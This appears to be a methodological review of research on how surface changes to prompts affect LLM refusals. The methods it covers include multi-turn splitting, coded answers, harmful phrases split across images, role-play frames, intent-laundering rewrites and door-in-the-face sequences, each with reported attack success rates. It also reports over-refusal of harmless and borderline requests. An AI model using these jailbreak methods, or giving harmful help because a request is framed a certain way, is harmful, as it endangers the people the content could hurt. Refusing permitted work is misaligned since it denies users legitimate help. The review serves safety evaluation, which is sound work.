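Across eight models, all released by mid-2024, the average attack success rate was 21.0 percent when the request was sent in one turn and 24.1 percent when it was split over several. These figures appear to leave out Welsh and Tamil, because they almost exactly match the averages for English answers with and without the letter code. In Welsh and Tamil, splitting the request lowered the success rate. The table averages the published rates for five of the models.

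| Language of the answer | One turn (%) | Several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English in letter code | 33 | 36 |
| Welsh | 52 | 26 |
| Tamil | 26 | 15 |

Averages also don't show which requests succeeded. For Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, 41.7 percent of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, so a safety test that used only single messages would have missed them. Another 8.3 percent worked only in a single turn, and the remaining half worked both ways.

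The models ran at temperature 1, so chance could explain part of the mismatch. But if chance explained all of it, the attacks that worked in only one form would be split about evenly between the two forms, and the split was five to one.

That ratio is hard to judge because Broomfield and colleagues report only percentages, not the number of attacks. The percentages, 41.7 and 8.3, are five twelfths and one twelfth, so there may have been as few as 12 successful attacks. With 12, the counts would be 5 and 1, giving an exact McNemar $p$-value of 0.22, while with 24 they would be 10 and 2, giving 0.04. The published standard errors suggest that Opus received fewer than 100 requests per version, so the counts were probably small.

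Even if splitting a request has a clear effect, the model's own replies might be the cause. In one published example, the model acknowledged each entry of the key, repeated the growing list and offered to apply it once the sentence arrived. It had agreed to the task about ten times before it received the harmful instruction.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* has a better design for studying earlier turns. Every arm ends with the same request, preceded by nothing, a larger request that the model should refuse, an easy request that it should answer, or an unrelated request that it should refuse. The easy request shows how much of an effect comes from having any earlier exchange, and the unrelated one shows how much comes from any earlier refusal.

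Other evidence suggests that extra turns have no consistent effect. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn tests on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use software tools. Refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points across eight models. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn test, and the other four refused less often. The two tests also used different prompt formats and tools, so this is not a controlled comparison.

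Splitting a request also affects safety filters. Broomfield and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, with GPT-4 checking the messages. It blocked every split attack but let through 52 percent of the same attacks sent as one message. This doesn't show that splitting makes attacks easier to recognize, because the filter also blocked 96 percent of harmless split conversations. A conversation counted as blocked if the filter flagged any message in it, so splitting gave the filter more chances to block it.

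### Text, one image or several

For a second experiment, Broomfield and colleagues wrote 500 harmful instructions in 13 versions each. Nine versions combine three languages (English, Welsh and Tamil) with three forms: plain text, one image of the harmful phrase, and several images that each show a fragment of it. The other four are in English and use colored backgrounds or a color-based code, in one image or several. They paired the images with a text instruction to work out the phrase and give detailed steps.

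Six models from 2024 gave unsafe answers to about 4.5 percent of the plain English requests. The reported averages for English images are 16.4 percent for one image and 28.4 percent for several, but these match the published table only if the first leaves out the color code and the second includes it. The rates are 16.4 and 24.7 percent without the code, and 17.2 and 28.4 percent with it. Unsafe answers are still more common with several images, but by about 8 points without the code or 11 with it, instead of 12.

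Whether one image or several was riskier also depended on the model. With plain white images, GPT-4o's rate rose from 13 percent for one image to 37 percent for several, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 72 to 30 percent.

Each request was run three times and counted as a success if any run succeeded. If every request had the same chance on each independent run, success rates of 16.4 and 28.4 percent would correspond to 5.8 and 10.5 percent per run, a gap of less than 5 points. If the same requests succeeded on every run, the gap per run would be 12 points. Publishing the results of each run would show which case is closer to the truth.

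### Refusal or failure to decode

In both experiments, a model scored zero if it refused the request or failed to decode it. The success rate was 8.58 percent for Welsh and Tamil images, compared with 22.35 percent for English ones. The lower rate is poor evidence of safety because the models rarely understood the Welsh and Tamil images (2.83 percent, compared with 44.82 percent for text).

Broomfield and colleagues report that single Welsh images succeeded against GPT-4o 86 percent of the time. That can't be right, because the model decoded only 3.6 percent of the images and a request it didn't decode should score zero. Either the judge counted harmful answers to some other question as successes, or one of the numbers is wrong. Leaving out this result would lower the 8.58 percent average to 5.2 percent.

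Failure to decode can also hide a large effect. In the experiment on turns, asking for an answer in the letter code seemed to make little difference.

| | One turn (%) | Several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, ordinary answer | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| All requests, answer in letter code | 20.2 | 23.7 |
| Understood requests, ordinary answer | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Understood requests, answer in letter code | 38.6 | 54.1 |

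Among the one-turn requests that the models understood, asking for a coded answer instead of an ordinary one raised the success rate from 22.9 to 38.6 percent. If no misunderstood request succeeded, the models understood about 95 percent of the requests for an ordinary answer (the overall success rate of 21.7 percent divided by 22.9 percent) but only 52 percent of those for a coded one. Broomfield and colleagues expect such attacks to become more effective as models get better at decoding.

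The lower half of the table probably overstates the effect, though, because the requests the models understood may be the easier ones. The evaluators also had to judge from the answers whether a model had understood the request. If they counted brief refusals as misunderstandings, they excluded safe answers and raised the success rate among the rest.

More recent evidence suggests that splitting a request between media lowers refusals more than putting all of it in an image. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 520 AdvBench requests into 11 versions using text, images, speech and video. They tested two small open models from early 2025, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and MiniCPM-o 2.6. The models refused about 97 percent of the time when the whole request came in one medium. When the text left out the key words and a second medium supplied them, Qwen refused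 about 75 percent of the time and MiniCPM about 50 percent.

To check that Qwen had recovered the meaning, Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity for each version with its activity for plain text. For the split requests, the cosine similarity fell to about 0.80 in the middle of the network and rose to about 0.90 later, so Qwen is unlikely to have misread them completely. But a request with one wrong word might score about the same, and the study counted refusals, so some of the drop in refusals could come from confused answers rather than harmful ones.

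### Rewriting the request in plain English

If an unfamiliar form lowers refusals, restoring the familiar form should bring them back. Broomfield and colleagues based a defence called the Structure Rewriting Guardrail on this idea. A model rewrites the whole input, including any images, as a plain English instruction. The same model then receives the rewritten instruction, and if it refuses, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input.

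They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against it, and with 90 harmless instructions presented in the same two ways. The guardrail cut the rate of unsafe answers from 44 to 6 percent, but the share of harmless inputs wrongly refused rose from 13 to 17 percent, or about seven more out of 180. With NeMo Guardrails, the rate of unsafe answers was 7 percent, but 42 percent of the harmless inputs were wrongly refused.

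GPT-4o both rewrote the requests in plain English and answered them, so it must have been able to decode most of the harmful ones. It could refuse a request once it had extracted and rewritten it, yet it helped when the same request stayed in the images. Its original unsafe answers were therefore not simply a failure to work out what the user wanted.

The unfamiliar form also made GPT-4o refuse more harmless requests, 13 percent in image form compared with 6 percent after rewriting. The full guardrail refuses 17 percent of harmless requests because an input has to pass both checks. The check on the rewritten instruction, used alone, missed 14 percent of the attacks. If every attack without an unsafe answer counts as refused, $d'$ rises from about 1.3 for the images to 2.6 for the rewritten text. This estimate is rough, since some of those attacks failed because GPT-4o couldn't decode them.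 It suggests that the images made GPT-4o worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and not just more willing to answer.

If an effect appears when a request's form is changed and disappears when the change is undone, that is good evidence that the change caused it. But rewriting the request undoes several things at once. It removes the request for detailed steps along with the images. Restating the "core intent" may also make the request blunter than the original. And rewriting lets the model decode the request before deciding whether to answer, instead of doing both together.

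An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the input and also asking the model to write out the decoded request before answering. The images and extra instructions would remain, but the harmful words would now appear in plain English. If the model started refusing again, the extra instructions could not be the main reason it had stopped.

### A blank image

Moving words into an image also adds an image, which may itself affect refusals. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by sending the same text with and without a blank white picture. The table gives percentages of 100 prompts, first without the picture and then with it. The borderline requests look harmful but are harmless.

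| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

For three of the four models, the blank picture raised refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. It also reduced unsafe answers by 5 to 18 points, although the 5-point drop for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance ($p = 0.063$). These models seem to have become more cautious about anything borderline, while neutral requests were mostly unaffected. The first borderline prompts covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the same three models with 300 prompts from ten categories, and refusals rose for every model in every category.

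They then looked for other explanations:

- **Length.** Images add to the amount of input the model has to process. Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model, refused 54 percent of borderline prompts without an image. With irrelevant text of about the same length as the largest image, it still refused 54 percent, but with the image it refused 86 percent.
- **The serving system.** Gemma 3 12B showed the same 7-point rise on a commercial service and on the researchers' own server.
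- **The particular image.** A line drawing of a rabbit had a similar or larger effect. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black picture produced 22 points more refusals than a white one of the same size.

Neither a black rectangle nor a white one carries any information about the request, so a sensible rule would treat them alike. The last result therefore weakens the possible defence that extra caution makes sense because people may attach images more often to risky requests.

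Telling a model to ignore the picture removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in refusals in the three affected models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely reacted to the picture, refused 47 percent of borderline prompts with this instruction, compared with 14 percent with the picture alone. In a test without any picture, telling the model to respond to the text raised its refusals by 10 points, and adding that any attached file was a placeholder raised them by another 16. Including "ignore the image" as a precaution may therefore introduce a second surface factor into an experiment.

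The effect can also go the other way. A blank picture raised the rate of unsafe answers from 48 to 81 percent on Pixtral 12B, an open model from 2024. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) likewise found opposite effects in two models from the same developer. Qwen2.5-VL 7B refused 90.7 percent of text requests without an image and 76.9 percent with a harmful image attached. Qwen3-VL 2B refused 85.6 percent without an image and 88 to 99 percent with one, even a blank one.

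*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals "drop by nearly half" when a moral dilemma appears as a picture instead of text. The refusal rate fell from 1.06 to 0.51 percent, an absolute difference of only about half a percentage point. A drawn scene is also not an exact copy of a written one, so the prompts may differ in more than format.

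The effect of attaching an image can also depend on how the request is worded. Zhang and colleagues encoded harmful requests in four ways and sent them to Qwen3-VL 8B with and without the blank picture. Adding the picture made unsafe answers less common with three of the encodings, two of them significantly, but raised them by 10 points with the fourth ($p = 0.052$). An experiment on text in images therefore needs two plain-text arms, one with a blank image and one without. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the effect of attaching any image for an effect of the text in it.

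### The same safety facts in different interfaces

The kind of response an experimenter asks for can matter as much as the form of the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SameFact* with 300 pairs of situations facing an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The situations in each pair share the same task, history and proposed action, such as uploading a file. They differ in one fact that determines whether the action is safe, such as whether a policy permits the upload. The safe situation serves as a benign twin, so that a general reluctance to act isn't mistaken for good judgment.

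The models gave a verdict (allow or block), chose between taking the proposed action and stopping, or continued the task with no limit on which action they took. For the last two, sensitivity is the percentage of safe cases in which the model takes the action minus the percentage of unsafe cases in which it does. For verdicts, it is the percentage of unsafe cases in which the model blocks the action minus the percentage of safe cases in which it does. A perfect model would score 100 points.

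| Model | Verdict | Act or stop | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

Every model was least sensitive when it could act freely. GLM blocked 59.4 percent of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but took 98.3 percent of them when it continued the task. The ranking of the results also changed. Across 24 combinations of model and type of fact, the rank correlation with the verdicts was 0.82 when models chose between acting and stopping, but only 0.47 when they could act freely.

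A verdict and an action are different outputs, so requests for them are not equivalent in the way that an encoded prompt and its original are. The requests in the last two columns are closer, but they still differ in how the decision is worded and which options are available. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a factorial experiment on these two factors. Wording the choice as a separate checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Limiting the options to acting or stopping raised sensitivity by 20.4 points for DeepSeek but lowered it by 6.3 points for Gemma.

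For DeepSeek, the two factors also depended on each other:

| | Act or stop | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint wording | 41.1 | 32.8 |
| Ordinary continuation | 42.1 | 9.7 |

Neither change alone reduced the model's sensitivity much, but together they removed most of it. The extra options mattered even though the six models chose an alternative action in only 111 of 43,200 responses.

Some of the pairs may be flawed. Two people checked 120 of them, and both accepted 105 on every criterion. Their most common doubt was whether the "unsafe" fact made the action unsafe. Flawed pairs would lower sensitivity in all three columns, but they could not easily explain why it falls from one column to the next, because every column uses the same pairs.

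## Does a new purpose, speaker or story leave the request the same?

A frame is text that specifies who is asking, why, or what story the request belongs to. Adding a frame may change the request, whereas encoding a prompt does not, because decoding it recovers the original exactly. The right answer often depends on the frame. For example, a tenant and a landlord who paste in the same rental contract and ask whether it is a good deal should get different answers.

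Framing is the hardest surface factor to isolate. When a frame lowers refusals, it may have kept the model from recognizing a harmful request, or it may have changed the request into one that deserves a different answer. Checking that the requested output is the same in both versions only partly settles which happened, because the user's purpose may still differ.

### Two views of what a frame may change

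On one view, a model should refuse to produce harmful material however the request is framed, because instructions spoken by a character in a story still work when the reader copies them out, and the model can't check whether the user is really a researcher. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) apply this view to scoring in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. Their judge counts concrete help with a harmful goal as harmful compliance even if the answer presents it as a simulation, an analysis or an account of what someone else did.

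On the other view, the context of a request should affect whether a model fulfils it. For example, a bank needs samples of fraudulent emails to train its staff to spot them, and a model would be wrong to refuse the bank because criminals also want such emails. Uppaal and colleagues' benchmark rests on this view, since it varies the user's purpose while keeping the task the same.

A little arithmetic shows when a stated purpose should matter. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask a certain question intend harm, and that 20 percent of the honest users and 5 percent of the malicious ones mention a job that would explain the question. Among people who mention the job, the odds of malice are

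$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.05}{0.20}=\frac{1}{396}.$$

Given the claim, malice is four times less likely. But if malicious users learn that the claim works and 80 percent of them start making it, the odds of malice rise to 4:99, and mentioning the job becomes a reason for suspicion.

Whether the model should answer also depends on the stakes. Suppose helping an honest user does good $B$ and helping a malicious one does harm $H$. Answering then does more good than harm on average when the odds of malice are below $B/H$. With $B/H = 1/200$, the model should refuse the plain question, answer it when the job claim is informative, and refuse again once malicious users make the same claim. If $H$ is a million times $B$, none of these claims comes close to justifying an answer. The two views are therefore partly about different requests. Refusing under any framing makes sense for the most dangerous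 outputs, but much less sense for fraudulent emails in a training course.

The first view needs evidence that framed answers contain the same usable help as answers to the plain request. A judge could remove the story from each answer and assess what is left, without knowing which version of the prompt produced it. The second view needs evidence of how often people who claim a purpose really have it. It also needs evidence that the model fits its answer to that purpose, for example by giving the bank's staff the warning signs of a fraud rather than a ready-made campaign. A lower refusal rate alone supports neither view, and framing doesn't always lower it. In Kucherenko and colleagues' study, claims of legal authority made three of the four small models refuse more.

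### Taking a role-play prompt apart

A role-play prompt usually combines several frames. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four such prompts, which cast the model as an academic analyst, a military officer, a security tester or a historian. Each prompt has three parts: a persona (the role and assignment), a scenario that presents the request as part of a situation, and a closing instruction that sets the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

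The first comparison was between plain requests and complete role-play prompts on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4 percent of the plain requests and 0 to 10.4 percent of the role-play prompts. For every model except Gemma, the plain prompts also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so this comparison changed two things at once.

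The factorial experiment fixed that problem. It tested all eight combinations of the three parts on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another public collection, and kept the system message the same. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance without a persona, averaged over the first three models.

| | No closing instruction (%) | Closing instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **No scenario** | 13.9 | 26.4 |
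| **Scenario** | 19.3 | 65.8 |

Added to a plain request, the scenario raises harmful compliance by 5.4 points and the closing instruction raises it by 12.5. If each part had the same effect whether or not the other was present, the two together would produce a rate of 13.9 + 5.4 + 12.5, or 31.8 percent. The actual rate is 65.8 percent. The extra 34.0 points are the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

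$$(65.8-26.4)-(19.3-13.9)=34.0.$$

Starting from the closing instruction gives the same result, because $(65.8-19.3)-(26.4-13.9)$ is also 34.0.

With Qwen 3 included, Chowdhury and colleagues report that the scenario raises harmful compliance by 38.4 points and the closing instruction by 53.7, with an interaction of 35.0. Each of the first two figures is the effect of adding one part when the other is already there. Subtracting the interaction gives the effects on a plain request, which are about 3.4 points for the scenario and 18.7 for the closing instruction. The two parts together raise harmful compliance by 57.1 points. This is less than the sum of the first two figures (92.1) because that sum counts the interaction twice.

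Two experimenters could therefore measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about how much stories matter, because adding a scenario to plain requests has little effect, while deleting the scenario from a finished role-play prompt has a large one.

When the persona is present, the interaction between the scenario and the closing instruction is −9.2 points. In the three-model averages, one part alone produces a rate of at most 26.4 percent, any two produce at least 50.5 percent, and all three produce 80.2 percent. The scenario and closing instruction may therefore have no special connection. A request may just need any two of the parts to look like role play.

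An experiment can test every combination and still miss an interaction if the analysis has no term for it. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested harmless knowledge questions in 32 versions, which combined two system instructions with four manipulative styles that could each be on or off. The regression they define has terms for interactions between the system instruction and each style, but none for interactions between styles. Leaving out the interaction between the role-play parts in the same way would average the scenario's effects of 3.4 and 38.4 points to about 21, hiding the difference between them.

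### Doubtful labels

The 95 percent interval for the role-play interaction runs from 32.9 to 37.0 points. It is narrow because it accounts only for the choice of requests and assumes every label is correct. But the language models used as judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 labels as uncertain, and 8,001 of those were labels of harmful compliance.

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how much the results could change if the doubtful labels were wrong. They found the lowest and highest results possible if every uncertain label could change, along with every label for an answer that was neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

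| Effect on harmful compliance | Estimate (points) | 95% interval | Range if doubtful labels may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with closing instruction present | 38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | 9.9 to 57.2 |
| Closing instruction, with scenario present | 53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | 17.9 to 66.1 |
| Persona, with both present | 12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | −26.5 to 46.3 |
| Interaction of scenario and closing instruction, no persona | 35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | −10.2 to 64.4 |
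| The same interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −76.3 to 53.5 |

Adding either the scenario or the closing instruction to a prompt that already has the other still has a positive effect in the worst case. The interaction could be positive or negative. Doubtful labels can change it more because it uses labels from four versions of each request, while each effect uses two.

The worst case is very unlikely, since it requires the errors in all four versions to have inflated the interaction. A judge that labels too many answers harmful would probably make many of the same mistakes in each version, and those would partly cancel. If only the answers labelled as neither refusal nor harmful compliance are relabelled, the interaction stays between 11.4 and 51.8 points. The interaction is therefore probably positive, but its size is much less certain than the narrow interval suggests.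 Having people check a few hundred answers from each version would narrow the range, but Chowdhury and colleagues report no representative human check.

The comparison between prompts also depends on whether a study counts refusals or harmful compliance. Averaged across the three models, the prompt that combined a persona with a scenario had a refusal rate of 23.6 percent, and the prompt that combined a scenario with a closing instruction had a rate of 23.7 percent. Harmful compliance was 50.5 percent for the first and 65.8 percent for the second, so a study that counted only refusals would have rated the two prompts equally risky.

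### Harm that the frame asks for

Each harmful request in the role-play study had a benign twin with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. These twins show that the role-play frames did more than present the request.

In later runs on 258 AdvBench pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues used the military and security-testing frames with a scenario and closing instruction but no persona. Averaged over the two frames, the judge found harmful compliance in 74 to 96 percent of answers to the harmful requests and 32 to 43 percent of answers to the harmless ones, depending on the model.

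The harmless requests shouldn't have produced harmful content, so much of it probably came from the frame. A frame that describes an attack and calls for a detailed report on it is already a harmful request, whatever the experimenter puts inside. The difference of 42 to 54 points between the harmful and harmless requests is therefore a better measure of the request's own contribution than the rate of 74 to 96 percent.

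Faulty twins could explain some of the harmful answers. Nobody independently validated the twins, and Chowdhury and colleagues found one that was still harmful and another that was garbled. Removing those two pairs barely changed the results they rechecked. The judge might also have been too strict. It received only the original request and the answer, without the full frame, so its harmful labels couldn't show whether the model was responding to the request or to the story around it.

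If a harmful answer is wrong under any framing, these answers are failures no matter where the harm came from. They are still a problem for the paired comparison, because the framed prompt asked for more than the plain one did.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether role play weakened the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the models' internal activity. For three models on AdvBench, in cases where role play had removed a refusal, 75 to 80 percent of the separation measured without role play remained while the model was reading the request, but only 9 to 14 percent remained just before the answer began. In cases where the model still refused, 26 to 30 percent remained just before the answer.

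This suggests that the models still registered a difference between the requests, but that the difference had less influence on how they began their answers. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, though, because the models read from left to right, so an instruction placed after the request cannot change their activity while they are reading the request.

### Comparing whole styles

Many studies of framing compare one complete prompt with another. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) did this and then ran a factorial experiment on the same cases, which shows how much the two kinds of estimate differ. It studied switching answers under pressure rather than refusal. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages, and whenever a model chose the correct option, the user proposed a wrong one. The analysis covers 1,415 correct first answers to 100 questions.

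The first experiment compared two styles of follow-up. In one, the user stated that the wrong option was correct. In the other, the user said that an earlier answer had suggested the wrong option and asked the model to check for itself. The share of cases in which models chose the wrong option at least once over three follow-ups was 29.3 percentage points higher with the assertive style. But the styles differ in how firmly the user speaks, whether the user asks for a check, and where the suggestion comes from, so the 29.3-point effect can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

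In the factorial experiment, every follow-up named the wrong option, and only the assertion and the request to check varied. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong option.

| | No request to check (%) | Request to check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggested as a possible answer** | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| **Stated as the correct answer** | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Assertion raised switching by 20.5 points without a request to check and by 40.2 points with one, an average of 30.4 and an interaction of 19.7. Asking the model to check greatly reduced switching after a suggestion but did little after an assertion.

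The closeness of 29.3 and 30.4 is a coincidence. The first figure covers a switch at any of three follow-ups in the African languages, while the second covers only the immediate answer to a follow-up in English. On the immediate answer, the two original styles differed by 19.0 points. In the table, a firm assertion without a request to check differs from a mild suggestion with one by 47.9 points, and the missing request accounts for 27.3 of those points. Crediting the whole difference to assertion would more than double its apparent effect.

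Even the factorial estimate depends on wording. Awuni and colleagues used three sets of phrases, and the effect of assertion ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points across them. The 95 percent interval is 28.4 to 32.3 points for those phrases alone, and widens to 20.7 to 42.0 when the calculation also resamples the phrases. The intervals in the role-play study also cover only its four frames, so they don't show how a fifth would perform.

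### Removing the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026) report a much larger effect in *Intent Laundering*. They argue that public collections of harmful requests are full of words that real attackers would avoid, and that these words trigger refusals more than the harmful intent does. To test this, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without the alarming language while keeping the harmful purpose and all the relevant details. They then sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

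| Collection | Requests | Attack success, original (%) | Attack success, first rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86 | 87.54 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55 | 79.10 |

These are averages over the ten models, with one rewrite per request, so extra attempts do not explain the gap. When Golchin and Wetter used failed rewrites as feedback for new ones, success rates eventually reached 90 to 100 percent for every model. On StrongREJECT, a set of requests they had not used to design the method, the first rewrite raised the average success rate from 3.54 to 88.06 percent. For that run, they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.

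Golchin and Wetter attribute the rise to the removal of alarming words, but their rewrites also replace real situations, people and institutions with invented ones, such as characters in a game or a fictional story. The main results don't include a version with neutral words in the real setting or one with the original words in an invented setting. Without those versions, readers can learn little about either change from the combined effect. In the role-play experiment, for example, a scenario added about 3 points to a plain request but 38 to a request that already included another change.

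How much an invented setting changes a request depends on what the model is asked to produce. A technical method that works in the story may also work outside it. But if the rewritten prompt asks for a hostile article about an invented people instead of a real minority, the article attacks no real group until someone puts the real name back. That may take only a moment, but the model has not written the text that the original request asked for.

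GPT-5.1, which wrote the rewrites, also provided the main check on this. Given a description of the original harmful purpose, it rated how unsafe each answer was with respect to that purpose and, separately, whether the answer would be practical in the real world after reasonable adjustments. Among the answers it rated unsafe after a first rewrite, it rated 99 percent practical on AdvBench and 98 percent on HarmBench. Because almost every answer passed, the practicality rating adds little assurance. The rewrites may have been very faithful, or GPT-5.1 may have been lenient about what counts as a reasonable adjustment.

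Answers to the original requests were judged with a different prompt, which had no practicality test. That test makes it harder for the rewrites to succeed, which would narrow the gap. But a judge looking for a harmful purpose may wrongly connect a harmless passage about a game to that purpose. An experimenter could measure this by giving the same judge answers to innocent questions about the same invented worlds and counting how many it marks as unsafe and practical.

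Errors like these are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Even if half of the successes on AdvBench were false, the rewrites would still succeed more than 40 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for the originals. This is good evidence that refusal depends heavily on how these requests are presented, but it does not separate the effect of the wording from that of the fiction.

Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another one, with an embedding similarity of at least 0.95. They removed near-duplicates using a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 requests. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated their intervals as if their 257 AdvBench requests came from 256 separate families, so the intervals are probably too narrow, even apart from the doubtful labels.

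### Asking for less after a refusal

The conversation before a request can also frame it. In every arm of the main experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the user's final message was a request for one critical opinion about a type of institution. In one arm, the user had first asked for a complete ranking of those institutions, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult to anyone who disagreed.

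In an August 2026 test of nine commercial models, making a larger request first raised the answer rate for some models and lowered it for others. Claude Opus 5 gave the opinion in 29.3 percent of conversations when asked directly and in 65.8 percent after the larger request, which it had almost always refused. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. Four of the five Anthropic models answered more often after the larger request, while the fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the largest models from OpenAI and Google answered less often.

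A different baseline would have changed these results. A refused request on an unrelated topic raised Opus 5's rate by 16.8 points, so nearly half of its 36.5-point gain may come from having refused anything at all. A harmless opening question lowered its rate to 10.8 percent, so using that conversation as the baseline would have increased the reported gain to 55 points.

It is also doubtful that Opus 5's gain is a safety failure. The smaller request asked for an opinion, phrased as an opinion, and according to the study, published rules for deployed models say not to refuse such requests because of their topic. By that standard, the refusals in the direct arm were mistakes.

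The gain disappeared on requests from public test collections that the models had refused. No model answered significantly more of them after a larger request, and Opus 5's answer rate fell by 13.3 points. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send, whereas the main experiment asked only for an opinion.

The study tested whether asking for usable content made the difference by rewriting 265 such requests as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In four attempts at each original request, the models had refused at least once and answered at least once. They answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts. Their earlier refusal rates suggest that they would have answered only about 29 every time if the rewriting had made no difference.

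A change this large is hard to attribute to chance, but it may have more than one cause. The study acknowledges that it had no control that reworded the request but kept the deliverable. A request for an explanation needs fewer alarming words than a request for a finished product, so some of the change could come from the effect that Golchin and Wetter describe. The rewritten requests also came only from collections of benign and controversial prompts, so the result doesn't show how models handle requests to explain the most dangerous subjects.

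A new purpose, speaker or story can remove refusals simply by turning a request for something usable into a request to explain it, as a question about history can. Experiments on framing can guard against this by ending both prompts with the same sentence stating exactly what the model should produce. Any remaining difference in refusals would then be harder to attribute to a difference in what the prompts request, although the frame could still change how the model interprets that sentence.

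## What does a surface effect reveal about its cause in training?

Even if a factorial experiment traced the whole effect of past-tense questions to tense alone, it would not explain why tense matters. The experiment changes only the prompts, not the model, so any training history that would produce the same answers fits the result equally well.

### Four candidate causes

The table sets out four possible explanations, using the past tense as the example.

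| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safety training lacked such inputs | Training on refusals of past-tense questions helps much more than training on as many refusals of direct requests |
| The model does not recognize the harm | Its internal activity is much the same for harmful and harmless past-tense questions, and it answers "no" when asked whether the question could cause harm |
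| The model recognizes the harm but does not refuse | Its internal activity still separates harmful questions from harmless ones, and strengthening its internal signal for refusal restores refusals |
| The model reads the question as a permitted request about history | It answers the historical question, but refuses if the user asks for the same details for use today |

These explanations can be true together. The missing-examples explanation is about training, while the other three describe what happens when the model reads a prompt. A model that never saw refusals of past-tense questions might fail to recognize the harm in them, or might recognize it and still answer. Mismatched generalization, the idea that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining, is compatible with either possibility.

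GPT-4o refused many more image attacks after rewriting them in plain English, but all four candidate explanations predict this, so restoring a request's original form does not help to choose between them.

The permitted-request explanation is especially hard to separate from a failure to recognize harm, because in both cases the model treats the question as acceptable. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) uses the term "temporal moral relativism" for a tendency to permit harm when a prompt presents it as history that nobody can act on. It tests for this by asking about the same act in the present, five years ago and ten years from now. More answers about the past would fit this tendency and a lack of past-tense training examples equally well.

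### Training on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the missing-examples explanation by adding such examples to a model's training. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, paired each with the same one-sentence refusal, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs. They also included ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They kept the 394 refusals in every run and varied only the number of conversations, from about 19,300, when refusals made up 2 percent of the data, to about 900, when they made up 30 percent.

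They then tested the model on the 50 requests they had held back, 20 times each, and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. GPT-4 judged the answers to the harmful requests.

| Refusals in the added training data | Past-tense requests with an unsafe answer (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

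The 74 percent appears to come from all 100 harmful requests, not the 50 in the test. The other two judges gave 47 and 73 percent for the same model, and 50 requests can't produce odd percentages. If 74 of the 100 requests succeeded, at least 24 of those were in the test half, so its starting rate was at least 48 percent. Even in that worst case, the smallest share of refusals halved the success rate.

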